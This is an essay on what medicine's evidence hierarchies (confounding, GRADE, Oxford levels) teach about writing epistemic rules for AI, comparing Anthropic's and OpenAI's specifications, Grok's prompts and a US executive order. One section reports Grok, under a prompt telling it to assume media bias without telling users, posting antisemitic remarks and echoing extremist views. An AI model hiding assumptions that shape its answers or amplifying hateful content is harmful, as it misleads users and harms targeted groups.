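# What codified evidence hierarchies in medicine teach about writing explicit epistemic rules for AI

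## Evidence hierarchies and epistemic rules: the basic ideas

An evidence hierarchy is a rule that ranks evidence mainly by the design of the study that produced it. Medicine has had written rules of this kind since 1979, when a Canadian task force on health check-ups sorted studies into levels. GRADE, the most widely used system today, dates from 2004. Doctors and the committees that advise them use these rules to decide how much to trust a drug trial, a survey of hospital records or a professor's opinion. AI developers now write comparable rules about how a model should weigh evidence, treat its sources and state its confidence. The medical rules have been used, disputed and revised for almost half a century, and AI developers can learn from that experience if the two cases are similar enough.

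### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Doctors once prescribed hormone replacement therapy to millions of healthy women on the hypothesis that it would protect their hearts. Randomised trials then showed that it did not and that it raised the incidence of breast cancer, as Djulbegovic and Guyatt recount in *Progress in evidence-based medicine* (2017).

A drug that does nothing for the heart can look protective if healthier people are more likely to take it. To use invented numbers, suppose that women who exercise and don't smoke have a 2% chance of a heart attack over ten years, and other women have a 6% chance. Suppose the careful women are also more likely to take hormones, so they make up three quarters of users but only a quarter of non-users. Among 1,000 users there will be about 30 heart attacks: 15 among the 750 careful women and 15 among the other 250. Among 1,000 non-users there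 will be about 50: 5 among the 250 careful women and 45 among the other 750. A researcher comparing the two groups would see 40% fewer heart attacks among users, entirely because of who chose to take the drug.

This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, so its effect is mistaken for the effect of the treatment. It is a persistent problem in observational studies, which compare people whose treatment the researchers did not assign. Researchers can correct for the factors they measured. If they recorded exercise and smoking, they can compare careful women with other careful women, and in the example the gap disappears. But some factors go unrecorded, often because researchers don't know what they are, and the analysis cannot correct for those.

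A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and treatment. If a coin toss assigns each of the 2,000 women to a group, the careful ones will split about evenly, and each group will have about 40 heart attacks. Random assignment also balances, on average, every factor that nobody has thought of, which no statistical correction can guarantee.

Luck can still affect the result, though. In a trial of this size, a useless drug will show a gap of ten or more heart attacks, in either direction, about one time in four. If patients who are doing badly drop out of one group more than the other, the groups stop being comparable. Researchers may also have measured a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol, instead of the heart attacks that patients care about. In *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992), the paper that launched the movement, the Evidence-Based Medicine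 Working Group pointed out that most patients to whom a doctor would like to apply a trial's results could not have enrolled in it, because they were too old, too sick or too uncooperative. And some questions will never get a trial. Nobody will assign teenagers to smoke, for example, so researchers used observational studies to establish that smoking causes lung cancer.

### From studies to advice

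One study seldom settles a question, so in a systematic review, researchers search for, appraise and summarize all the studies on it. They state their method, which lets readers check whether they left out studies they disliked. If they also pool the results statistically, the pooling is called a meta-analysis.

A guideline panel turns evidence into recommendations for care, which a review doesn't provide. The panel makes two separate judgements. The first is certainty of evidence ("quality" in older texts), which is how sure one may be that the true effect lies in a stated range or on one side of a threshold. The second is strength of recommendation, which is how firmly the panel advises for or against an action.

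The two can differ because people want different things. *Evidence based medicine* (Smith and Rennie, 2014) summarises an example from an oral history by David Sackett, who directed the department at McMaster University where much of this thinking began. Warfarin lowers the small risk of stroke in patients with a common heart rhythm disorder, but it can cause bleeding. Sackett said most patients regard a stroke as about four times worse than a bleed, and on that weighting the drug is about 11 times more likely to help than to harm. The factor of four came from patients, and no trial of warfarin could have supplied it. A patient who dreaded bleeding far more could accept the trial results and still sensibly refuse the drug.

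### Why medicine wanted written rules

Before evidence hierarchies, a doctor with a hard question asked an expert or read a textbook written by one. Smith and Rennie call this "expert based medicine". Several people who later campaigned against it had begun to doubt it as students. In 1969 Brian Haynes, later a professor at McMaster, attended a lecture on Freud's theories and asked the lecturer for evidence that they were true. The lecturer replied that he didn't think there was any, and that the head of the department, a Freudian, had sent him to give the talk.

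In 1992, Elliot Antman and colleagues published better evidence against the experts. They pooled the randomised trials of heart attack treatments in order of publication, redoing the analysis as they added each trial. They then compared what the trials could have shown in a given year with what review articles and textbook chapters recommended, over a span of 30 years. Rennie and Chalmers (2009) report the results in *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. Drugs that dissolve blood clots cut deaths by about a fifth, yet it took 13 years from when pooled trials could have shown that they worked until more than half of the experts recommended them, even for limited uses. For drugs that stop clots from forming, the lag was ten years. In other cases, experts went on recommending treatments that did nothing for survival or were possibly harmful.

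Rennie and Chalmers are not neutral here. Rennie handled the paper as an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and Chalmers used it to promote the Cochrane Collaboration, the network for systematic reviews that he had conceived. The study also covers only one condition, and it measures the experts against a calculation that hardly anyone was doing when they wrote. It still shows fairly convincingly that knowledgeable people reading a large literature informally can miss a life-saving result for a decade, though not that the experts were careless or corrupt. Their readers had little chance of noticing, because review articles usually didn't describe how the author had found or chosen the studies.

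The remedy proposed at McMaster was to teach ordinary doctors to judge the evidence for themselves. Sackett had run courses there in "critical appraisal" since 1978. In 1990 his younger colleague Gordon Guyatt took over the training programme for hospital residents and wanted them to base treatment on evidence of what worked instead of relying on what authorities told them. He first called the approach "scientific medicine", which enraged the laboratory scientists on the faculty, who thought the term described their own work. His second name, "evidence-based medicine", stuck, and it reached the wider profession in a short 1991 editorial, according to Zimerman's history of the movement, *Evidence-Based Medicine* (2013). Djulbegovic and Guyatt write that the aim that year was to teach front-line clinicians to assess the credibility of research, understand its results and work out how to apply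 them in everyday practice.

The 1992 paper by the working group, which Guyatt chaired, was more combative, and Zimerman compares its language to a political manifesto. The paper opens with a man of 43 who has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In the old way, the resident asks a senior colleague, who says the risk is high but can't put a number on it, and the patient goes home vaguely afraid. In the new way, she searches a database, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68, finds one relevant study and checks it against the criteria she has learned for judging studies of prognosis. She can then tell him that his risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year, and that it will probably fall below 20% if he goes 18 months without a seizure.

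Under the old assumptions, clinical experience, an understanding of how the body works and common sense were together enough for choosing treatments. The working group held that experience and physiology were necessary but not enough, that doctors also needed "certain rules of evidence", and that authority deserved much less weight than it was getting. Opponents took this as contempt for experience, and the paper denies this at some length.

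The rules were short, and those for a study of treatment began with two questions: did the researchers assign patients at random, and did they account for all of them at the end? The group warned teachers against letting students conclude that a study without randomisation is worthless. It also wanted teachers to say aloud what each decision was based on, and gave two examples. In the first, the teacher explains that a patient has a 4% risk of a major vascular event in the year after a heart attack and that aspirin cuts this risk by a quarter, so 100 such patients must take it to prevent one event. In the second, the teacher admits that nobody has properly studied how long to give antibiotics after pneumonia, that ten days is an arbitrary choice, and that somewhat more or less would be equally reasonable.

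Patients' wishes hardly figured in the paper, as Guyatt later acknowledged, but they became central over the next five years. The other large change was in who would use the rules. The rules were first written so that a young doctor could challenge a professor. After a decade of teaching, the movement concluded that few clinicians would ever acquire the necessary skills, and that those who did would seldom have time to use them. Its leaders turned to evidence that others had already processed, especially guidelines, so the rules were now written largely for committees.

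### Epistemic rules for an AI

An epistemic rule is an explicit instruction on how to weigh evidence, treat sources, form conclusions or express confidence. AI developers may include such rules in a model specification, the document that states how their models should behave. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that developers should write epistemic rules as openly as they write ethical ones, and sorts epistemic rules into three kinds.

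Rules about evidence cover what counts as evidence, how much weight each type gets and what to do when the evidence conflicts. An evidence hierarchy is one such rule. Rules about sources cover when it matters who is speaking, how to judge a speaker's credibility and whether to tell the user that the speaker's identity affected the answer. Here Loi mainly distinguishes claims one can inspect from claims one has to take on trust. A mathematical proof is equally good whoever wrote it, but the speaker matters when the claim rests on testimony. For example, a conservative institute arguing for a carbon tax offers different evidence from an environmental group making the same argument. Rules about uncertainty cover when to express doubt and how to keep confidence in line with accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims made with that confidence that prove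 true. The pneumonia speech of 1992 follows a rule about uncertainty, applied to a human teacher.

In practice the kinds overlap. To judge a manufacturer's trial of its own drug correctly, a reader needs to assess both the evidence and the source.

"Belief", when applied to an AI system, is shorthand for what the system asserts and how confidently. It is not a claim about the system's inner life. Loi uses the word in the same way, and points out that the case for explicit rules doesn't depend on whether a model really believes anything, because its answers affect what people think either way.

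The rules for AI should be written down for much the same reason as in medicine. A model without written rules still weighs evidence somehow, as the textbook authors did, but users can't see how. In a small exploratory audit, Loi had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rate policy arguments attributed to various politicians and institutes. At the end of one conversation, the model wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence, not on who makes it. At the end of another, it wrote that the exercise showed how important it is to consider the source. Either principle can be defended, but the model gave no criterion for choosing between them. These few remarks were picked from 26 runs, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

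### Where panels and models differ

A guideline panel meets a few times on one question. Its members have usually treated patients with the condition, and they can object when a rule gives an absurd result. The 1992 paper relied on this sort of judgement, since it told teachers to point out cases where a study violates a criterion without weakening the inference. A model answers millions of questions, most of which the people who wrote its rules never imagined. It generally answers alone, so it has to find for itself any exception they left to good sense.

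A model's errors are also likely to spread more widely than a doctor's. A doctor who overrates a weak study harms their own patients, and a colleague may judge the study correctly. A model that makes the same mistake is likely to repeat it to every user who asks a similar question. The difference is one of degree, because textbooks spread errors too. Five years after a systematic review had shown that clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a heart attack, the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefit as unproven. But doctors can consult other textbooks, and they may have seen the benefit in their own patients.

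The last difference favours AI. The founders of evidence-based medicine admitted that they could not prove their approach made patients healthier, since nobody was likely to run a long-term randomised trial comparing two kinds of medical education. They wrote that their rationale was compelling, but that compelling rationales had often proved misleading. For the time being, they recommended the approach to people who found the rationale convincing, and to sceptics who thought it would do no harm and be more fun.

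A developer can test how a rule affects a model much more easily than anyone can test how a rule affects a guideline panel. In a preregistered study, one whose plan is made public before data collection, Loi collected 2,976 ratings of six short arguments from five chat systems and one automated evaluator. Only the name of the supposed author changed, and each rating was requested afresh, with no memory of earlier ones. Nobody could convene a guideline panel 3,000 times under those conditions. A developer can run the same test before and after rewriting a rule to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

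Such a test measures how a model responds to a source's name. Testing whether a rule leads to more accurate answers is harder, because it requires cases with known answers, and in medicine those often come from trials that take years.

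## The epistemic rules AI developers have written

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave, with passages on truth, evidence and confidence. These passages mostly describe a result, such as confidence in proportion to the evidence, and leave the method to the model, so they don't much resemble a medical evidence hierarchy. xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the US government have written shorter and blunter rules.

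### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The web edition, *Claude’s Constitution*, still opened with nearly the same preface in late November.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) starts from a choice that medicine has also faced, between clear rules and good judgement. Rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rule writers can't foresee every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly in the wrong situation can defeat the rule's purpose. Judgement adapts to new cases but is harder for outsiders to predict and evaluate.

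Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when errors would be so severe that predictability is critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward people for manipulating the model. Otherwise they generally favour judgement. Their constitution has seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to build biological weapons, but none covers how to weigh evidence.

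Anthropic gives two reasons for preferring judgment to strict rules. The first is that a model can learn more from a narrow rule than its developers intended. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. The second is that Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic would rather trust it as people trust "experienced senior professionals" than give it a checklist.

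Medicine's history is some evidence against that second reason. Senior professionals wrote the textbooks that lagged so far behind the trials of clot-dissolving drugs. The comparison isn't decisive, because a model can read far more than a textbook author could, but it suggests that general ability is weak evidence that someone will weigh a large literature well.

Askell and colleagues want honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, although it isn't one, and they rule out even white lies. Claude should be "calibrated", which means that its uncertainty should match the evidence and sound reasoning, and that it should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even where this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Askell and colleagues forbid giving deliberately vague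 answers to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice".

The honesty clauses give no test for what counts as "good reason". A model that had pooled the heart attack trials in the 1970s would have had good reason to contradict the textbooks, and it would have been right. The observational studies of hormone replacement, read alone, would have seemed an equally good reason to overrule anyone who doubted the drug, but a model that did so would have been wrong. The two cases differ in the design of the studies, which is what readers use an evidence hierarchy to assess.

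Another clause asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, though it may still call a claim false. Askell and colleagues worry that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its views could make opinion more uniform. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off the balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice, but they cannot tell Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

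The honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions. A persuasive essay that a user requested is not a lie, and Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Questions about alternative medicine call for more care, but Askell and colleagues attribute this mostly to the rules on avoiding harm rather than the honesty rules.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and released the newest edition on 29 October 2026. It announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*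 and judged the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI has titled its section on truth "Seek the truth together". It describes this as a balance in which the model should default to objectivity and not steer users with an agenda, while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. OpenAI also wants the model to clarify assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate. In the 2025 text, OpenAI told the model to describe the significant views on a disputed topic without giving undue weight to those that lack factual support.

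Every rule in the Spec has an authority level, which determines who can override it. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which mostly forbid dangerous or illegal things, but they can override defaults. Hints in the conversation are enough to override a guideline, such as a rule about tone, while a user-level default requires an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity at user level and explains that these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, which keeps the change visible. Mowshowitz notes that users can still explicitly override user-level principles under the October edition.

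OpenAI sets a stricter rule for itself than for its customers. It has promised that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything) to deliberately compromise objectivity.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gave the expression of doubt weaker protection than truth. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that edition, lists the rules against lying and sycophancy at user level, along with the rule to assume an objective point of view, but it lists "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline. A user who seemed impatient, or who liked short answers, could therefore lead the model to drop a caveat without asking it to. This matters because a caveat is often part of the factual content. "This drug prevents strokes" and "one small trial suggests that this drug prevents strokes" are different claims, though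 a model that replaces the second with the first hasn't exactly lied.

The 2024 edition was more specific about confidence. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The ranking leaves open the main question of how sure a model must be before it stops hedging.

For illustration, the outcomes in OpenAI's ranking could be scored 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4. If the model has a probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 2p − 4(1 − p) on average and a hedged one scores p − (1 − p). The confident answer scores higher when p is above 75%. If a confident error scores −10 instead, the threshold rises to 90%. Both sets of scores are consistent with OpenAI's ranking. A 75% threshold might be fine for a question about a film's release date, but even 90% might be too low for a question about a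 drug dose.

OpenAI fills some of these gaps with decision rubrics and worked examples. A decision rubric lists considerations for the model to balance where no mechanical rule would work. For actions with side effects, for instance, the list includes avoiding irreversible steps and keeping the action in proportion to the goal. A worked example gives a short request, often a hard one near the boundary of a rule, with a good answer and usually a bad one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

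The teachers' speeches in the 1992 paper on evidence-based medicine served a similar purpose. A student could learn from the one about pneumonia how to admit that nobody knows the answer. Such examples help only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the October edition of OpenAI's rules have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in a difficult case.

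OpenAI also argues for written rules, whereas Anthropic emphasises judgement. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in domains with objective success criteria, such as mathematics. An earlier rule told models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learned to do this in training without the rule. On questions of value, however, OpenAI says there may be no answer that everyone accepts, and the public needs a text to debate. Epistemic rules fit neither case neatly. Whether a drug works is a factual question, but training can't correct a model's answer to it as readily as it can correct arithmetic.

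### How a written rule reaches a model

Publishing a rule doesn't change a model. A developer has to get it in somehow, and there are a few ways to do this.

Anthropic introduced a training method called Constitutional AI in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and those choices provide the reward for further training. Anthropic uses its 2026 constitution similarly, to produce synthetic training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

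OpenAI has trained some models to reason over the text of a specification, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model with the relevant rules in its prompt writes out its reasoning about a request and then answers. Another model grades the results. OpenAI then trains on the highly graded results with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules on its own.

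The quickest way to give a model epistemic rules is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. It needs no training and takes effect at once, but it is also easy to change in a hurry.

None of these methods guarantees compliance. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new edition and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. These documents are therefore statements of intent, and whether a model weighs evidence as its developer wishes has to be tested separately.

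### Grok's instructions and the US government's rule

xAI began publishing the system prompts for Grok in May 2025, after the chatbot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In early July the company added two epistemic rules to the prompt of the version that answers people on the social network X. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and added that it need not tell the user so. The other told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

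On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's prompt.

Nobody can say how much the two epistemic rules contributed to Grok's behavior. In an account published four days later, xAI blamed other text. It said that an update had for 16 hours fed the bot old instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering, to be engaging and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. But xAI had an interest in describing the fault as narrow and technical, and no outsider could rerun the bot with only one line changed.

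Grok's rules were poor anyway. Requiring claims to be "well substantiated" is a safeguard only if the model has a standard of substantiation, and the prompt supplied none. The media rule told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, but not how much to discount them. A model could follow it by checking a newspaper column against other sources, or by discarding the column and trusting an anonymous post instead. And because the rule told Grok that it need not mention this assumption, users couldn't tell when it had affected an answer. Later that month, people noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead.

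President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

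Hardly anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI would object to that sentence on its own. The wording about uncertainty is close to what both companies already ask of their models. But like "good reason" and "well substantiated", the word "reliable" comes with no procedure for telling which information qualifies. This gap matters more here because the government is both the customer and the interpreter of the rule. The order lists certain views on race and sex as distortions of the truth, which gives a vendor a fairly strong hint about how officials might read the rule.

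### A hierarchy for models, or principles

Heston (2026) proposes supplying the missing standard by applying medicine's evidence hierarchy to AI. Under such a rule, a model asked whether a drug works would give the most weight to a systematic review of randomised trials, less to an observational study, and the least to an expert's unsupported opinion. A tester could check compliance by changing the study design in a prompt and seeing whether the model's confidence changed. Claude could also consult the rule when deciding whether it has good reason to disagree with an official body.

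Loi rejects fixed weights, at least for testimony, meaning claims a reader has to take partly on trust. The October 2026 revision of *Epistemic Constitutionalism* contrasts two ways of designing epistemic rules.

In the design Loi calls Platonic, the designers decide what correct reasoning is and train the model to match it. The model judges an argument by its logic and evidence and ignores who made it. Loi takes the name from Karl Popper's criticism of political philosophies that assume privileged access to the truth. Loi thinks this design is right for claims that anyone can inspect, but argues that most of what AI systems encounter is testimony.

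Loi prefers a Liberal design, in the constitutional rather than party-political sense. Its rules govern how a model reasons and leave the conclusion open. To decide which rules to include, Loi borrows a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under this test, a policy for forming beliefs is acceptable if nobody who wants a cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. A policy of hiding one's reasons fails because anyone who needed to correct the reasoning could reasonably object.

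This test produces eight principles, including the seven described here. Under them, a model should open its reasons and its judgements about sources to examination (transparency) and show whether a claim came from training, inference, the conversation or a search (provenance). It must not overclaim or hedge excessively (calibration), and it must not distort the positions in a dispute (representation fairness). Its judgements should not shift when someone merely rephrases the question (gaming resistance). It should answer objections with reasons (challenge-responsiveness) and change its policies when the reasons are good, but not under social pressure alone (revisability).

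Only the last principle, costly signal crediting, conflicts with fixed weights. A speaker who argues against their own apparent interests may deserve extra credit, because people seldom do that without a reason. Loi's conditions are that the speaker really made the statement, that they really stood to lose by making it, and that the model has enough context to judge both. Four "orientations" set out what the model should examine: what position it would expect from the speaker, what the speaker would lose by departing from that position, which parts of the claim the model can inspect for itself, and how well placed the speaker is to know.

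Loi considers whether a Platonic designer could write all this down as rules, for example by giving every source the same bonus for taking an unexpected position. The objection is that a progressive who defends a conservative policy may lose more, or less, than a conservative who does the reverse, and the amounts vary by institution and country. A uniform bonus can't reflect these differences, and writing a rule for each situation would be "an endless task as contexts multiply". Loi concludes that a model needs to be able to reason about credibility case by case.

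### Testing the argument against fixed weights

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a carbon tax is equally likely to work or not. A conservative institute would endorse the tax 10% of the time if it would work and 1% of the time if it wouldn't, while an environmental group would endorse it 90% and 60% of the time. The institute is ten times more likely to endorse the tax if it would work, so its endorsement should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 91%. An endorsement from the environmental group should raise it only to 60%.

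There might also be a 5% chance, whether or not the tax would work, that someone has made up an endorsement and put the institute's name on it. The reader would then see such an endorsement 15% of the time if the tax would work and 6% of the time if it wouldn't. Confidence should rise only to about 71%, which is half the increase there would be without the risk of forgery.

So Loi is right that no single weight could suit every source. But only the inputs changed between cases, and a developer could write down the method of calculation in advance. Loi also sets several firm rules about sources. A model must separate the quality of an argument from the credibility of its source and from doubts about who made it, and it must infer a source's expected position from its record, not from stereotypes. Loi's argument is therefore an objection only to fixed inputs.

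Leaving the inputs to the model has a drawback too, because it makes faults hard to detect. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same principles and reach different judgements. That may be healthy in a community of inquirers, but a tester who finds that two models disagree about a source can't tell whether either has broken a rule. Loi leaves it to future work to develop standards that an auditor could apply.

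Anthropic's own conditions for preferring rules seem to fit this case better than Loi allows. One condition is that judgement may not be robust enough, and Loi's experiments on source attribution began with the worry that models handle sources inconsistently. Another is that people could exploit the absence of firm commitments. Loi cites advice from Robert Cialdini, who writes about persuasion, to admit a weakness before making one's case, because audiences take the admission as a sign of honesty. If a model were known to reward reluctant admissions, many people would soon fake them. As fakes become more common, the credit such admissions deserve falls towards zero, and a model looking at a single web page is unlikely to notice the change.

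A developer is better placed to notice, because it can go through thousands of such statements and count how many were fake, or how often a given kind of source turned out to be wrong. Askell and colleagues similarly defend Anthropic's more specific guidelines by arguing that the company sees patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. The developer could use such counts to set a default weight, and the model could depart from it when it knew more about the case and could explain why. The 1992 working group wanted doctors to treat its criteria for studies in a similar way, as defaults they could override for a good reason.

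## Ranking evidence by study design

The ranking of evidence that Heston would give to AI models goes back to the Canadian task force of 1979. Later groups kept its basic order and revised it, mostly by adding exceptions.

### From three levels to a pyramid

The task force rated randomised trials as good evidence (level I), cohort and case-control studies as fair (level II), and expert opinion as poor (level III), according to *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Eccles and colleagues, 2004). A cohort study follows people who take a treatment and people who don't, and compares what happens to the two groups. A case-control study starts with people who already have a disease and people who don't, and finds out which of them had the treatment earlier.

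The strength of a recommendation followed automatically from the quality of the evidence, so good evidence led to a strong recommendation, grade A. A panel using this rule would have strongly recommended warfarin because the trials were good, no matter how much patients feared bleeding.

The scheme was easy to use, but Atkins and colleagues list three questions it left to unstated judgement: whether a small, badly designed trial is still level I, whether trials that contradict each other are still level I, and whether an observational study is always level II, however convincing. Two panels could answer these questions differently and still print the same label. A modified version, which the Asian guidelines in *Diet and inflammatory bowel disease* reproduce, splits level II into three and adds grades for evidence against a treatment. But evidence from "at least one" randomised trial still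 counts as level I, whatever the other trials found.

David Sackett dealt with part of the first question in 1986, in rules for recommending antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots. He reserved level I for large randomised trials with clear-cut results and put small trials with uncertain results at level II. The lower levels were, in order, comparisons with untreated patients from the same period, comparisons with patients from the past, and reports on treated patients with no comparison group. Level I supported a grade A recommendation, level II a grade B, and everything else a grade C. The ranking now took account of chance, but the grade still followed directly from the level.

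The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford answered all three of the 1979 questions in an early version of its table, which the *Bologna Guidelines for Diagnosis and Management of Adhesive Small Bowel Obstruction (ASBO)* reprint. A trial that lost more than a fifth of its patients to follow-up dropped to the level of a single cohort study. A systematic review reached the top level only if the results of its trials were broadly consistent. "All or none" evidence counted as level 1 without any randomisation, for example when every patient used to die of a disease and some now survive on the treatment.

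The Oxford table also had separate columns for different types of question. The man in the 1992 paper wanted to know whether he would have another seizure. That is a question about prognosis, which a drug trial wouldn't have answered. The best single study for it is a cohort that follows patients from the start of their illness.

In 2011 the Oxford centre shortened the table. *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021) quotes the levels for treatments. Systematic reviews of randomised trials are at the top, together with n-of-1 trials, in which a single patient alternates between treatments. Single randomised trials come second, along with observational studies that show a "dramatic effect". Other cohort studies come third, case-control studies and reports without a proper comparison group fourth, and reasoning from mechanisms last.

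Most people, though, know the hierarchy as a pyramid. Blunt, in *The origins of evidence pyramids*, traces the earliest one to an online course by a medical library in Brooklyn. It was on the web by May 2000 and may date from 1997. By 2001 dentists in California were recommending it, and a scholar of social work in England was criticising it. The pyramid lacked Oxford's columns and exceptions, but it added unusual levels for animal and test-tube research and placed them below "Ideas, Editorials, Opinions". Blunt, who has studied 196 hierarchies, calls this order startling, and readers can't tell from the picture whether its makers had a reason for it.

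### Twelve assessors and six systems

Around 2000, the people who would later launch GRADE compared six prominent systems. These came from the American College of Chest Physicians, the Australian National Health and Medical Research Council, the Oxford centre, the Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network, and the US task forces on preventive services and on community programmes. Twelve assessors independently judged each system against twelve criteria. The criteria included whether the system suited different questions and audiences, whether it was clear and simple, how often it called for subjective decisions, whether it left out anything important, and whether two people using it would get the same result.

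The assessors agreed poorly with one another, but they did agree that the Oxford levels worked for all four kinds of question they considered: whether a treatment works, whether it does harm, how to diagnose a disease and how the disease will develop. They also thought Oxford had too many categories. In general, clearer systems were less simple. Most assessors found no system that patients could use. When asked whether ratings were reproducible, they usually answered "not sure", and half thought ratings under the Australian system probably weren't.

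This is rather weak evidence about the systems, and by the 1979 standards it would be level III, expert opinion. Nobody had trained the assessors or discussed the criteria with them beforehand, so some judged whether a system was clear to the panel using it and others whether its output was clear to doctors. Most had helped to develop one of the six systems, which Atkins and colleagues admit may have biased them, and they were also about to propose a replacement.

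A simple count from the same paper is more reliable. Atkins and colleagues found 51 organisations that had graded two or more guidelines with an explicit system, and 22 of these had produced at least ten guidelines. All the systems were variants of the six. A doctor reading guidelines from several organisations therefore had to learn several codes for much the same idea.

After discussing the results, the group did agree on some points. It wanted panels to judge the quality of evidence separately from the balance of benefits and harms, so that a level of evidence would no longer lead automatically to a recommendation. It also wanted to remove systematic reviews from the ranking, because a well-conducted review may find only poor studies, or none. The Oxford centre still kept systematic reviews at the top of its ranking in 2011.

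### What "ranks higher" means

Suppose researchers randomly assigned 80 patients to a new drug or an older one, and 30 dropped out, mostly from the new-drug group. Another team followed 50,000 people who had just started one of the same two drugs, with good records of their earlier health and of nearly every heart attack afterwards. The trial favours the new drug and the cohort study favours the older one. All the hierarchies rank randomised trials above cohort studies, but Jerkert shows that this ranking can mean several things.

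The ranking could mean that any trial is stronger than any cohort study, in which case the reader should believe the trial regardless of the dropouts. On an even stricter reading, no number of cohort studies could outweigh one trial.

It could also mean that trials are typically stronger. Someone who knew only the two studies' designs should then favor the trial, but could reasonably switch to the cohort study after learning about the dropouts.

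The ranking could also mean that an ideal trial provides stronger evidence than an ideal cohort study. We can't use that reading to rank these two studies, because the trial is far from ideal, but it is a reason to run a better trial. Jerkert mentions a weaker version, in which the ranking holds for any trial that is good enough. Someone would then have to decide what counts as good enough, and this trial would probably not qualify.

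Jerkert's remaining reading is that a trial is stronger evidence if everything else is equal. This is seldom the case, because trials usually have stricter entry criteria than observational studies. If we compare a trial with reasoning about mechanisms, it is hard to see what "everything else" would refer to.

Two study designs can rank in one order "typically" and in the opposite order "ideally". If three trials scored 30, 40 and 90 for strength and three cohort studies scored 50, 55 and 60, the typical cohort study would be stronger than the typical trial, but the best study would be a trial.

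Critics of evidence-based medicine have mostly attacked the "always" reading, with some reason, since one handbook by supporters advised doctors to stop reading if a study wasn't randomised and go on to the next one. Jerkert thinks this advice may be sensible for a doctor with a few minutes to decide, but untenable for a panel with months. Other supporters have said that the ranking isn't absolute. In Jerkert's view, GRADE best fits the "typically" reading, because evidence from trials starts with a higher rating than observational evidence, and raters can then move either kind up or down.

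None of the readings provides a method for combining studies. If a trial and a cohort study have different biases, their ranks don't determine which to trust.

### Comparing the two designs

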